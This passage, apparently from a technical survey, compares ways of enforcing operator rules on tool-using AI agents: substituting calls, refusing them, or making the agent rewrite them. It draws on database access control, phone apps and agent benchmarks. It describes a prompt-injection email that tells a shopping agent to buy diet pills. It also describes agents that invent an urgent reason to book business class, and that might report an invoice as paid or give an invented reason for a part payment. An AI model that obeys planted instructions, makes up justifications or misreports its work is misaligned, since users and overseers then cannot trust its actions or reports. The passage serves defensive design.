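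Bielova and Massacci (2012) make the general point that the two conditions don't distinguish a monitor that makes a small change from one that drops the whole execution. An office harness would be sound and transparent whether it replaced every forbidden payment with a one-cent transfer or ignored every call after the first forbidden one. Ray's measure of lost usefulness has the same gap, because it counts only the permitted calls that the gate alters.

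*Towards Practical Enforcement Theories* (Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti, 2009) gives a hospital example in which one doctor leaves out a required entry while requesting a drug. A standard automaton would then stop all doctors' requests for all drugs. To avoid this, Bielova and Massacci (2012) treat work as a series of repeated rounds and remove only the bad ones, so the faulty request would fail and the others would go ahead.

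Another answer is to limit how much the output may differ from the input. *Predictability of Enforcement* (2011) adds a third condition, "no surprises on bad input", modelled on continuity in calculus. A small enough change in the input of a continuous function changes the output only slightly. Similarly, if a request is almost valid, the action that runs should be close to the one the agent requested.

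This requires a way to measure the distance between two sequences. A common method counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. By that count, the executed actions in the office table are five steps from the requested ones. Refusing the five forbidden calls also scores five, one deletion for each call, so a simple count gives no reason to prefer substitution.

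A better measure would need to reflect how close a soft delete is to a permanent one, which depends on why the user asked. For a manager tidying a customer list, the two are almost the same. For a former customer with a legal right to erasure, a soft delete may be no better than a refusal, and it is worse than one if everyone thinks the data is gone. So a small correction respects the request only if whoever wrote the substitution rule understood the purpose of the request. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes a related burden on rule writers, who with most methods must specify how to correct a violation as well as what counts as one.

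### Shields

Distance is easier to measure in reactive systems, which are machines that respond continuously to their surroundings. Halting is also a poor option for many of them. A pacemaker that stops sending pulses may harm the patient more than one that sends a slightly mistimed pulse. After faulty software led to recalls of pacemakers and other implants, *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues) proposed runtime enforcement as an extra layer of protection for pacemakers.

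A shield is a monitor between a controller and the machine it controls. It passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. Its designers aim for minimal deviation, meaning the shield intervenes only when it must, stays close to the controller's original action, and hands back control as soon as it can. If a car's cruise control would set the speed to 120 kilometres an hour where the limit is 100, the shield sets it to 100. Ray traces the idea to work by Bloem and colleagues in 2015 and by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018. The 2018 work applied it to controllers that learn from experience, which raises the separate problem of how they respond to replaced actions.

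Capping a speed is much like capping a payment, except that the car's controller gets a reading of the actual speed a moment after the correction and can work from that. The office agent has only the receipt for its payment unless it checks the bank balance. Ray points out further differences. Shields assume that software can check exactly whether a state is safe, and that a finite model can describe the system. An agent's calls can contain any text or number, and a rule such as "no personal data in emails" depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

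*MENTOR* (2026), a shield for language-model agents, blocks forbidden calls instead of replacing them. It then returns advice, which may be a call the agent should make first or a corrected set of arguments. A second version intervenes as the model writes, ruling out pieces of text that would form an unsafe call. In both versions the model itself writes the call that runs, so the requested and executed actions match.

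### Substitute data in Android apps

The most detailed evidence that software can keep working when given substitutes comes from phones. In 2011, Android users had to grant an app every permission it asked for or not install it. *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, by Hornyack, Han and colleagues, presented AppFence, a modified version of Android that gave apps substitute data without telling them. An app that asked for the user's contacts received an empty list, and one that asked for the user's location received the same fixed coordinates every time. An app that asked for the phone's identity number received a false one, which stayed the same within that app but differed between apps.

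The researchers wrote scripts that used 50 popular apps as a person might, then compared screenshots with and without AppFence. They also tested a second method, which gave apps the real data but blocked any message that would send it off the phone.

| Worst effect on the app | Substitute data | Blocked messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 |
| Advertisements disappeared | 0 | 11 |
| Lost a secondary function | 14 | 10 |
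| Crashed or lost its main function | 8 | 13 |

The researchers didn't regard missing advertisements as harm to the user. If the apps that lost their advertisements count as unharmed, substitution's lead in the first row shrinks to 28 apps against 27 for blocking. Its advantage is clearer in the number of broken apps, since substitution broke 8 and blocking broke 13. With the better method for each app, 33 of the 50 would have run without side effects. The other 17 needed to send out real data to do what the user wanted. For example, an app that finds nearby cafés is useless if it has the wrong location.

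Substitution worked best for data that users never see. Among the 43 apps that asked for the phone's identity number, supplying a false number broke none, though six games could no longer load a high-score profile shared with other games. Blocking the request broke eight or nine. For contacts, which users do see, substitution did worse than blocking, harming four of 14 apps rather than two. This pattern suggests that an office agent could safely write a temporary file to a different folder but should not add up salaries from an incomplete list.

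The AppFence experiments also compared silent and open blocking. In the silent version, the app received confirmation that its message had been sent, and in the open version it received the error that a phone in airplane mode would give. When the researchers blocked private data to all destinations, the two versions produced identical counts. When they blocked all traffic to advertising servers, the silent version broke two apps and the open version broke five. Some apps in the silent version may have waited forever for an answer, while some in the open version behaved as if there were no network at all. That response fit the error, which gave a false reason for the failure, so the experiment doesn't show how the apps would have coped with an accurate one.

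The 50 apps requested an unusual amount of private data, so the results probably overstate the harm to apps in general. On the other hand, each test lasted about three and a half minutes and covered only what appeared on the screen, so it would have missed a false value that caused trouble a week later. Also, unlike the office agent, most apps don't write their users a report of what they have done.

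### Evidence from language-model agents

Researchers have done very little to measure the effects of rewriting a language model's tool calls before they run. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives agents the same jobs twice, once with forbidden calls refused and once with them rewritten, and compares how much useful work gets done.

The nearest measurement is in *RAIL Guard* (2026), which tests ways of correcting unsafe behaviour by AI models. Rewriting a model's text made things worse in 12.4% of cases. In a separate experiment, agents revised their own plans after receiving safety feedback about a tool call, and none of the 31 revisions switched to a different unsafe call. *RAIL Guard* treats this as a sign that revising a plan is safer than rewriting content.

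That is weak evidence against substitution. Rewriting a passage is much more open-ended than changing 5,000 to 1,000. The second sample is also small. If 9% of revisions led to another unsafe call, 31 revisions in a row would avoid one about one time in 20.

Other recent systems let work continue without rewriting the agent's call. *ToolSafe* (2026) gives the agent feedback before a risky call runs instead of ending the task. Agent-C constrains the model while it writes the call and has raised task success, but this result supports having the agent write the safer call itself rather than replacing the call afterward.

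Companies already sell or distribute software that can rewrite calls, including Claude Code and Strands Agents, so operators are adopting the method ahead of the evidence. But "rewrite" doesn't always mean substituting another call. LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to many different models, has a *Tool Permission Guardrail* that lets operators choose between "block" and "rewrite" for a disallowed tool. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo when no rule allows the weather tool. With "block", the application receives an error that names the tool and says it was denied. With "rewrite", the user receives an ordinary reply saying that the model can't fetch live weather because it has no real-time internet access. No safer call runs, and the user gets the wrong reason, since the application had supplied a weather tool but the operator's settings disallowed it.

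## The case for running a call as written or refusing it

In LiteLLM's weather example, an operator who chose "rewrite" over "block" gave the user a smoother reply but a false explanation. Supporters of strict refusal think substitution sacrifices accuracy for smoothness far too often. They would have the harness either run a call exactly as the agent wrote it or run nothing and return an error indicating that nothing ran. Under this rule, E(a), the sequence that runs when the agent requests a, must be either a or the empty sequence ε.

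One reason is that an agent plans from its tools' documentation. The office agent called the payment tool with an amount of 5,000 because the tool is documented as paying the amount given. If a hook lowers the agent's payments, the same call pays 5,000 euros when the manager makes it and 1,000 when the agent does. The documentation is then wrong for the agent, which can't predict what its calls will do unless it knows what every hook does.

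A refusal is also easy to report accurately, because "nothing ran" is true for every tool. An accurate receipt for a substitution needs details that depend on the tool, such as the requested and actual amounts for a payment or the retention period for a soft delete. The operator has to write that receipt because the tool's default message often omits these details.

The third reason concerns responsibility, because a substituted action may be one that nobody chose. The manager wanted to pay 5,000 euros and the agent requested that amount, but the hook changes the payment to 1,000. The hook's author may have written it months earlier and didn't know about this invoice. The supplier may take the part payment as a sign that the office disputes the rest, though nobody involved decided to send that signal. A harness that only refuses can also do harm, but the agent chose every action it runs.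 INTACT, a proposal for tool-using agents, adopts the same rule that a call should run as intended or not at all.

### Truman and non-Truman databases

Database designers have faced the same choice since the 1970s. *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* (Stonebraker and Wong, 1974) describes how INGRES, a database system then under construction at Berkeley, would restrict users to data they were allowed to see. INGRES adds each user's restrictions to their query and runs the result. If Smith may see only his own record and requests Jones's salary, the system looks for an employee whose name is both Jones and Smith, and finds nobody. The method takes little computation, and the rest of the system needs no further checks after INGRES changes the query.

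Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, named this approach the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero doesn't know that his world is staged. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, express it as an equation. Let Q be the user's query, D the whole database and D_u the part that the user may see. The system replaces Q with a safe query Q_s such that:

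Q_s(D) = Q(D_u)

The answer is correct for D_u, but the user wanted to know about D. In an example from Kanza and colleagues, a student, Alice, is allowed to see only her own grades and asks for the highest grade in her databases course. The system returns her own highest grade in the course, and she may conclude that she is the best in the class.

Rizvi and colleagues instead proposed a non-Truman model, which runs a query unchanged if it is valid and otherwise rejects it and notifies the user. In the seminar slides *Access Control by Query Modification*, Byun (2004) explains how the system tests validity. An administrator defines authorization views, which are stored queries whose results the user may see. A new query is valid if the user could have got the same answer from those views alone. For example, student number 11, who may see only their own grades, can compute the average of student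 11's grades, but the system rejects their query for the average of all grades. Kanza and colleagues point out that a query's meaning then no longer depends on the access rules, so everyone who gets an answer to the same query gets the same answer.

Both models are in use. According to *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015), systems that sort users and data into security levels follow the Truman model, while the permission system built into SQL, the standard database language, follows the non-Truman one. Byun classes Oracle's Virtual Private Database, which adds a condition to each user's query, as a Truman system. But even a product built on rewriting may refuse a forbidden change to the data. In Byun's example, an Oracle policy returns only the user's own rows when they request a whole table, but rejects an attempt to insert a row in someone else's name.

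### The average salary

Stonebraker and Wong saw the problem with misleading answers in 1974. Their example uses a company of six people:

| Employee | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Toy | 10,000 |
| Jones | Toy | 15,000 |
| Adams | Candy | 12,000 |
| Evans | Candy | 14,000 |
| Baker | Admin | 20,000 |
| Harding | Admin | 40,000 |

Suppose Adams is allowed to see only the toy department's salaries and asks for the company's average salary. The true figure is 111,000 / 6 = 18,500. If INGRES adds the restriction inside the average, it computes (10,000 + 15,000) / 2 = 12,500, which the two researchers concede is "probably not what he wants". Because 12,500 looks plausible, Adams, who earns 12,000, would think their pay was close to the company average, when it is about a third below it.

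Stonebraker and Wong show that truthfully answering all questions about averages also fails to keep individual salaries secret. Suppose Adams wants to know what Evans earns. Four employees have names from Evans onward in the alphabet, and their average salary is 19,750, so together they earn 79,000. The three whose names come after Evans earn 65,000 together, so Evans earns 79,000 − 65,000 = 14,000. Adams could work this out from two averages and a count, even if the system refused to average very small groups.

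INGRES therefore let administrators choose a compromise, in which it gives the true average when a query covers a whole table and adds the restriction otherwise. If Adams requests the average salary, the answer is 18,500, but if Adams requests the average salary of everyone whose name comes after "AAAAA", the answer is 12,500, even though that condition includes everyone. Stonebraker and Wong accepted that logically identical queries could give different answers in exchange for flexibility.

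Rewriting can even hide data that the user has permission to see. In another of their examples, Jones is allowed to see the names and salaries of all employees who earn more than their managers. Jones requests a list of those people, but the system applies the restriction to the managers as well, so the list contains only employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A simpler query would have returned the full list, but Jones has no reason to try one because the first query appeared to work. If the system had rejected that query, Jones would at least have had a reason to try another.

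A non-Truman database would give Adams either 18,500 or an error. If the company doesn't mind its staff knowing the average, the administrator can authorize a view that contains only that figure.

### Redacted tool results

A hook that removes the directors' rows from the salary file works like a Truman database. The agent sums the remaining rows, D_u, and reports 400,000 euros, when the sum over the full file, D, is 600,000.

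The harness is in a worse position than the database, which can reject a query because it contains the word "average". The harness receives only a request to read a file, before the agent has done any arithmetic. It can't determine whether the agent will add up the rows, which gives a wrong total, or look up one employee's pay, which works. A strict harness must therefore refuse the whole file unless the operator supplies a narrower tool that returns only the total.

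Such a tool would have the same weakness as INGRES's truthful averages. An agent that can also read the ten employees' rows could subtract 400,000 from 600,000 and learn that the two directors earn 200,000 between them. If that figure is confidential, refusing the agent either the rows or the true total is the only way to protect the directors without misleading anyone about what is missing.

Redaction can also add false entries to an answer. Suppose the agent lists unpaid invoices by taking all invoices and removing those that appear in the payment records. If a hook has hidden confidential payments to the company's lawyers, the lawyers' invoices will look unpaid, and the agent may pay them again.

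Requests that change data can go wrong in the same way. INGRES handled deletions and replacements as it handled reads, and PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes policies that limit which rows a user can read, insert, update or delete. If a restricted user tries to give every employee a 3% raise, such a system may update only the rows that user is allowed to change and leave everyone else on their old pay.

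### Gates on an airline's booking system

Refusing forbidden calls can help agents finish their work rather than prevent it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found this in one setting, the airline jobs in τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change a database of bookings. The airline's rules are in a document that the agent must follow, but the tools don't enforce them. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid this.

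When the agent ran without added protection, 78% of its observed failures left the database in the wrong state but produced no tool error. The agent could break a rule, receive a normal receipt and tell the customer that everything was done.

The researchers put four gates in front of the tools. A gate is a short piece of code that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject":

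g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

One gate rejects cancellations that the rules forbid. Another rejects baggage changes with the wrong price or allowance, and a third rejects any change to the number of passengers. The last rejects changes to any record the agent hasn't read in the current session. The gates can't edit a call or write to the database. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can make a new plan.

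Each agent attempted all 50 jobs five times with the gates and five times without them. The researchers then repeated the experiment on the smaller model with 15 new attempts per job. An attempt counted as a success if its final state passed the benchmark's check.

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first experiment | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat | 30.8% | 43.1% |
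| GPT-4o mini, jobs that succeeded in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o mini, a small model, gained 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat found nearly the same gain, so luck is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.2 is much stronger and still attempted forbidden changes, but its result is less certain because the interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and there was no repeat.

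The improvement came mostly from the 26 jobs in which a gate rejected something. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on those jobs and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, though the smaller rise could be chance. In one job, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules don't allow. The cancellation gate checks the booking itself, so the false information doesn't affect it. Agents with this gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without gates succeeded at most once in 16.

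These results contradict the claim that enforcement always reduces useful work. They are only indirect evidence against substitution, because Reddy and colleagues compared gates with no gates and didn't test rewriting calls. Still, when a booking should be left alone, a hook that replaced a forbidden cancellation with some permitted change would also have left the database wrong. Part of the gain may come from the reasons given with the rejections, whose effect the experiment didn't separate from that of blocking.

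Refusals can also be mistaken. The researchers audited five gates, including one they left out of the final set, by comparing each rejected call with a correct solution to the job. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. Across the five gates, 63 of 320 rejections blocked a call that the correct solution contained. The cancellation gate provided almost all of the benefit, and removing any one of the others from the set of five raised the success rate.

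In a shop where the tools already enforced the rules, adding gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, though a programming error in the gates explains much of it. The researchers showed a benefit only in the airline setting, and they tested the gates on the same jobs they had written them for. They also set the harness to run the original call if a gate crashed. That avoids needless refusals, but an operator who wants a guarantee would need the harness to refuse the call instead.

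### Work left undone

The main objection to refusal is that the agent often can't find another way to do the job. In one airline job, the same check kept blocking GPT-4o mini's calls, and the model failed all five attempts. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and colleagues measured how often agents reached their goal in runs where at least one call had been blocked or had failed. The rate ranged from about 21% for the larger of their two models on airline jobs to nearly zero on the harder shop jobs.

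Those figures make refusal look worse than it is, because the models failed most jobs anyway. In the two designs with a checker, 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors. The gap is small, although runs with rejections may differ in other ways.

Giving the model more attempts wouldn't have helped much. Over 95% of rejection streaks ended after one rejection, so the model's next proposal usually passed the checker, even if the job later failed. In 28 runs, the checker rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. The harness ran the last proposal anyway after the third rejection, so the experiment didn't test strict refusal.

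The checked agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Much of the increase comes from the design, which adds a planning step and uses a language model as the checker. Reddy and colleagues' gates are ordinary code that makes no model calls, so the only extra tokens come from the agent's response to a rejection.

Supporters of refusal reply that an unfinished job is at least visible. If the harness refuses the 5,000-euro payment, the bank, the accounts and the agent's receipt all show that the office hasn't paid the invoice, and the manager can approve the full amount in one step. If the harness silently pays 1,000 euros instead, the manager must first discover that the records don't match and then work out how much the office still owes. This argument depends on the agent passing on the refusal and somebody reading the message before the invoice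 is overdue.

Running a call as written or refusing it also works better for single calls than for plans. Suppose the agent cancels the office's old phone contract and then tries to sign a new one, which the harness refuses because the price is too high. The harness followed the rule for both calls, but the office now has no phone service. The agent knows that the first call ran and the second didn't, so it can try to restore the old contract, but it would have been better to check the price before cancelling anything.

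### When part of an answer is enough

A strict rule can also refuse harmless requests. Zhang and Mendelzon, in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, describe an employee who may see progress reports for any project they work on. The employee wants to know who has reported progress on both of two projects. The simplest validity test rejects the query even when the employee works on both, because in some possible version of the database they do not. Zhang and Mendelzon call this "unnecessarily harsh".

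A looser test, called conditional validity, considers only the versions of the database that match what the user can already see. It would accept this query, but it takes more computation. Zhang and Mendelzon prove that, for a common class of queries, the underlying problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Kanza and colleagues warn that for more general queries there may be no procedure that always gives an answer. A practical system will therefore reject some queries it could safely have run.

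Refusal is hardest to defend when partial data is clearly useful and the caller knows it is partial. A salesperson who opens the customer list and sees only their own customers has what they need, while an error message would leave them with no list at all. If the office manager wants to know whether any employee below director level earns less than the minimum wage, the ten permitted rows give a complete answer.

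PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, has row policies that normally filter results without an error. According to postgresqlco.nf's *row security*, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings, a user can turn off the `row_security` setting so that any query a policy would have filtered fails instead. The guide recommends this where missing rows could cause incorrect results. PostgreSQL's backup program, pg_dump, does it by default, which makes sense because an incomplete backup may go unnoticed until someone needs to restore it.

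Visa's partial approvals also avoid all three objections to rewriting, because the shop can plan for them, gets an accurate receipt and has agreed to them in advance. Refusing the card outright would only inconvenience a customer who could have paid the rest in cash.

Supporters of strict refusal can accept a partial result if the caller requests it. The office agent could ask for the ten employees' rows and receive exactly those, but only if it knew that such a request would be allowed.

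## The case for having the agent write the safer call itself

The office agent can ask for the ten permitted salary rows only if it knows the harness will allow the request. The harness can block the forbidden call, explain the rule and have the agent write another. It then runs exactly what the agent wrote, so "Transfer complete" refers to the transfer the agent requested.

Supporters also argue that the agent can choose a better replacement than a hook can, because it has read the user's message. For example, an agent that learns it may only soft-delete records could do that when a manager is tidying a customer list, but check with a person when the request concerns a former customer with a legal right to erasure.

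Developers have used two methods to get the agent to write the safer call itself. With feedback, the agent writes the forbidden call, and the harness blocks it and returns a specific suggestion. With constrained generation, software intervenes while the model is still writing, so the forbidden call never reaches the harness.

### Feedback on a blocked call

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that suggests safer versions of risky commands. If an agent requests `chmod 777`, which lets every user of a computer change a file, AgentTrust suggests `chmod 755`, which lets only the file's owner change it. AgentTrust doesn't run the suggestion, so the agent has to request the safer command itself.

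A fixed list of corrections works when the command itself looks dangerous. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) deals with calls that look harmless. In one example, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a shirt they have bought before. The agent opens the user's email to find a verification code for the checkout, and one email contains an instruction to buy diet pills. The agent's call to buy the pills looks like any other purchase. It breaks the rule only because the product number came from an email instead of the user's order history.

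To catch this, the researchers store everything the harness sees in database tables, with one table for each tool's inputs and another for its outputs. When the agent makes a call, the software treats it as a request to add a row to the tool's input table. It first checks the row, and the records its values came from, against a list of policies. A policy for the office's payments might look like this:

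```
SOURCE REQUIRED ReadSupplierOutput S
SINK PayInvoiceInput P
CONSTRAINT P.account = S.account AND P.amount <= 1000
ON FAIL RETRY('Use the account in the supplier file. The limit is 1,000 euros.')
```

The sink is the table that the policy protects, and the source is where the values must come from. A payment to an account number that the agent found in an email would fail, however small the amount. The agent would then receive the condition that failed, the message in the last line and the names of the tables to use. It writes its next attempt as a database query that selects values from those tables, so the software can trace each value to its origin and check the call again.

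The researchers tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents do shopping, programming and everyday jobs while planted instructions try to divert them. An agent running on the open model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its jobs, and none of the attacks succeeded. Nine existing defences either let many attacks through or prevented much of the useful work. The researchers then kept the policies the same and changed only what happened after a violation:

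| Response to a violation | Change in jobs completed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Block the call with a general message | −10.5 points |
| Block the call with specific feedback | +6.5 points |

The specific message improved usefulness by 17 points over the general one without weakening the protection, since all three responses kept successful attacks close to zero.

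The office would probably gain less from feedback. In AgentDyn, an attack diverts the agent from a job that the rules allow, so feedback only has to return it to that job. Summers and colleagues also had a language model write policies for each job from the user's request, so a message such as "buy the shirt from the order history" partly repeats the job. The office's payment limit is a standing rule, and the user's own request breaks it. Overly strict policies can also prevent useful work, and on a related benchmark they lowered the success rate of one strong model, Kimi K2.5.

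Two other experiments compared specific feedback with a plain denial. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports one of them, a test on 70 attack cases in which the harness had denied a call. When agents were told which condition had failed, they completed the user's task after half of the denials, more often than agents that received "Tool call denied" or no message. No attack succeeded.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports weaker results. Feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, but agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the call for only 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Some of the other denied actions may have had no permitted version. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

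### Mistaken calls and forbidden calls

Agents respond much better to feedback when it helps them do what they were already trying to do. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents' calls that could not work, often because they named a file or a piece of code that didn't exist. Its software works out what a call depends on and checks those conditions without running the call. If a condition is false, the software blocks the call and tells the agent which condition failed. In one run, an agent tried to start a script that used a missing package, and after the warning it created what was missing.

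The researchers first let an agent work on 385 programming tasks and recorded warnings without blocking anything. They then repeated the 49 tasks that had produced warnings and blocked the flagged calls. The agent made the mistake again in 46 of these tasks, and in 45 of those its first replacement ran successfully.

A larger test gave a lower rate. Of 78 first replacements, 73 removed the problem named in the warning and 66 ran without an error. Blocking the faulty calls reduced the agents' working time by 15.8% and their token use by 11.8%. The agents solved 48 of 79 tasks with or without blocking.

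These calls contained mistakes but weren't forbidden. When an agent tries to run a test with the wrong file name, the corrected call does everything the agent was trying to do. No correction can do the same for the 5,000-euro payment, because the rule forbids what the manager asked for. So the 45 successes in 46 show that agents can act on a precise message, but not that they would accept a limit on their task.

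*Agents as Software* (2026) similarly distinguishes violations an agent can recover from and those it can't. If the agent skipped a confirmation or relied on old data, the harness should help it repair the plan. If no permitted route exists, the harness should stop the agent or ask a person. In the office, paying an invoice before reading it would be recoverable, while paying more than the limit would require asking the manager.

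### When agents ignore the suggestion

An agent may also repeat the blocked call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models do this mainly because having the failed call in their history makes them more likely to write it again. In one test, the models' most likely output after a failure was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the call appeared. The error message made repetition slightly more likely still, perhaps because it had to name the tool and the faulty argument again. When the failure was in a program the model had written, the error message pushed the model slightly towards a different answer, so the models weren't simply unable to read errors.

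The content of the message matters too. In a travel-booking test in *MENTOR*, company rules allowed business class on a short flight only for an urgent reason, which the user hadn't given. The booking tool's error mentioned this requirement, and unprotected agents often invented a reason. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. MENTOR's feedback instead included the same booking in economy class, which gave the agent a permitted call to copy.

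MENTOR also uses feedback for rules that require an action. If the office agent tried to finish while still logged in to the bank, MENTOR would keep the job open and suggest the logout call. The agent would then make the call itself, so the harness wouldn't have to insert an action the agent didn't know about. But the agent may never follow the suggestion. On one benchmark, the researchers let agents finish after 25 calls even if duties remained.

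### Agent-C: checking drafts as the model writes

Constrained generation can keep the rejected call out of the agent's history. A language model generates text one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step. The software that runs the model then picks one. If that software has the operator's rules, it can exclude some tokens, or go back and pick again, before the harness receives a call.

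Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this with a system called Agent-C. Its rules can cover the order of calls. Suppose the office agent must read an invoice before paying it. In logic, the rule is:

∀t: tool(t) = pay ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = read ∧ invoice(t′) = invoice(t)

For every step t at which the agent pays an invoice, there must be an earlier step t′ at which it read the same one. Agent-C then handles each call as follows:

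1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word where the tool needs a number, the model rewrites it immediately.
2. Agent-C adds the finished draft to the record of earlier calls. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks whether the extended record can still satisfy the rules.
3. If it can, the call runs.
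4. If it can't, Agent-C discards the draft, returns to the point before the tool's name and has the model write a new one. A penalty makes the rejected text less likely to recur.
5. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in the history instead.

Agent-C accepts a draft c when Ψ ∧ ⟦τ :: c⟧ is satisfiable, where Ψ stands for the rules and τ is the record so far. It therefore lets the model finish a forbidden draft before discarding it.

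Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and jobs | No protection | AgentSpec, refusing forbidden calls | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, shop | 25.5 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 17.3 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5 | not tested | 80.5 |
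| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | not tested | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0 | not tested | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | not tested | 42.8 |

Agents with Agent-C never broke the rules, even in separate tests where a user tried to make them. The stronger models' job completion rates rose by 1.5 to 4.8 points. Agent-C did much better on the shop jobs than AgentSpec, which refuses forbidden calls, but slightly worse on the airline jobs with the same model. AgentSpec also failed to catch some violations, so part of Agent-C's lead in the shop comes from enforcing the rules more completely, not from having the model rewrite its calls.

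### MENTOR: masking a tool name and an amount

MENTOR calls its version that returns written advice the prompt shield. A second version, the token shield, gives the same advice but also changes the model's probabilities while it writes. It masks some tokens, which means setting their probability to zero, and boosts tokens that lead towards a suggested call. For each token x with probability p(x), the new value is:

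- 0 if the shield masks x
- p(x) + ηb if the shield boosts x
- p(x) otherwise

The software then rescales the values so they add up to 1. The researchers set η, the strength of the boost, to 0.5. The number b starts at 1 and rises each time the agent puts off the suggested call.

Suppose the office has three migration tools, called `migrate_live`, `migrate_copy` and `migrate_status`, and the agent may never use the first. All three names begin with the same text, so the shield can't mask that part without blocking the permitted tools as well. It waits until the model has written `migrate_` and then masks `live`. The probabilities might change like this:

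| Next token | Original probability | After masking `live` | After also boosting `copy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `live` | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| `copy` | 15% | 75% | 93% |
| `status` | 5% | 25% | 7% |

The shield can mask a tool's name only if every possible call to that tool is forbidden. Small payments are allowed, so the shield has to act on the amount instead. Suppose the model would write 5000 as two tokens, `5` and `000`. MENTOR masks only the token that would complete a forbidden value, so it allows `5` and then masks `000`. The model might write `00` instead and pay 500 euros, or stop after `5` and pay 5 euros. Both amounts are within the limit, but nobody wanted either. Boosting the tokens of a suggested amount, such as 1000, makes such unwanted amounts less likely.

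MENTOR also has to identify which values to mask. It looks for forbidden ones in the agent's history and in earlier suggestions, so it would find the invoice's 5,000 euros but might miss 4,999. It also treats each argument separately, so it can miss two that are forbidden only in combination. For these reasons, it still checks the finished call and blocks it if necessary.

### Advice compared with masking

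The researchers compared the two shields on MANTRA and AgentOrca, benchmarks that test agents on work with written procedures. The figures below are the percentage of jobs that agents completed correctly in all five attempts, averaged over four types of work in MANTRA and two in AgentOrca.

| Model | MANTRA, prompt shield | MANTRA, token shield | AgentOrca, prompt shield | AgentOrca, token shield |
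|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 42 | 81 | 51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56 | 48 | 86 | 71 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60 | 49 | 91 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 49 | 81 | 71 |

The prompt shield did better than the token shield in every comparison in the table except Llama 3.1 on MANTRA, where the model sometimes kept repeating blocked calls despite the advice and the token shield doubled its score. Both shields give the same advice, so the token shield's changes to the probabilities seem to have made most models less reliable. When the researchers used the token shield, they also turned off the usual filter that removes very unlikely tokens, which may have contributed.

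An operator with a model that can follow instructions would therefore do better to start with written advice. Masking may be worth adding for a model that keeps ignoring the advice.

### The unpaid 4,000 euros

If the office agent writes the call for a 1,000-euro payment itself, its history matches the bank statement. But the supplier is still owed 4,000 euros, just as after a substitution, and the manager may still hear that the invoice has been paid. The risk of that false report depends on how the agent came to write the smaller amount.

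With feedback, the agent's history contains its call for 5,000 euros, the reason for the refusal and its new call for 1,000, so the agent can explain what happened. It could also skip the part payment and ask the manager to approve the full amount. A hook that rewrites the call removes that option.

Agent-C removes the rejected draft, so the history contains the manager's request to pay a 5,000-euro invoice, the agent's call to pay 1,000, and the message "Transfer complete". Nothing explains why the amounts differ. When the agent writes its report, it might overlook the difference, or treat its call as a deliberate first instalment and give the manager an invented reason. Kamath and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks and obeyed the rules, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

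Masking also weakens the argument that the agent chose the safer action. In the migration example, the model gave the live database a much higher probability until the shield changed the probabilities. If a shield leaves only one possible call, the operator's rule determines the action, just as it would with a hook. The remaining advantage over a hook is that the call in the history is the one that ran.

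An operator could restore the missing explanation by adding a note to the history that the payment limit had affected the call. Given the evidence on repeated calls, it would be safer for the note to state the limit without reprinting the rejected draft. MENTOR's rules offer another option, because they can require one of two outcomes before the agent finishes:

F(paid_in_full ∨ manager_told)

Here F means "at some point before the job ends". After paying 1,000 euros, the agent would have to message the manager before it could finish. MENTOR could confirm that the agent sent a message but can't ensure that its wording is accurate, so the message might still omit the 4,000 euros.

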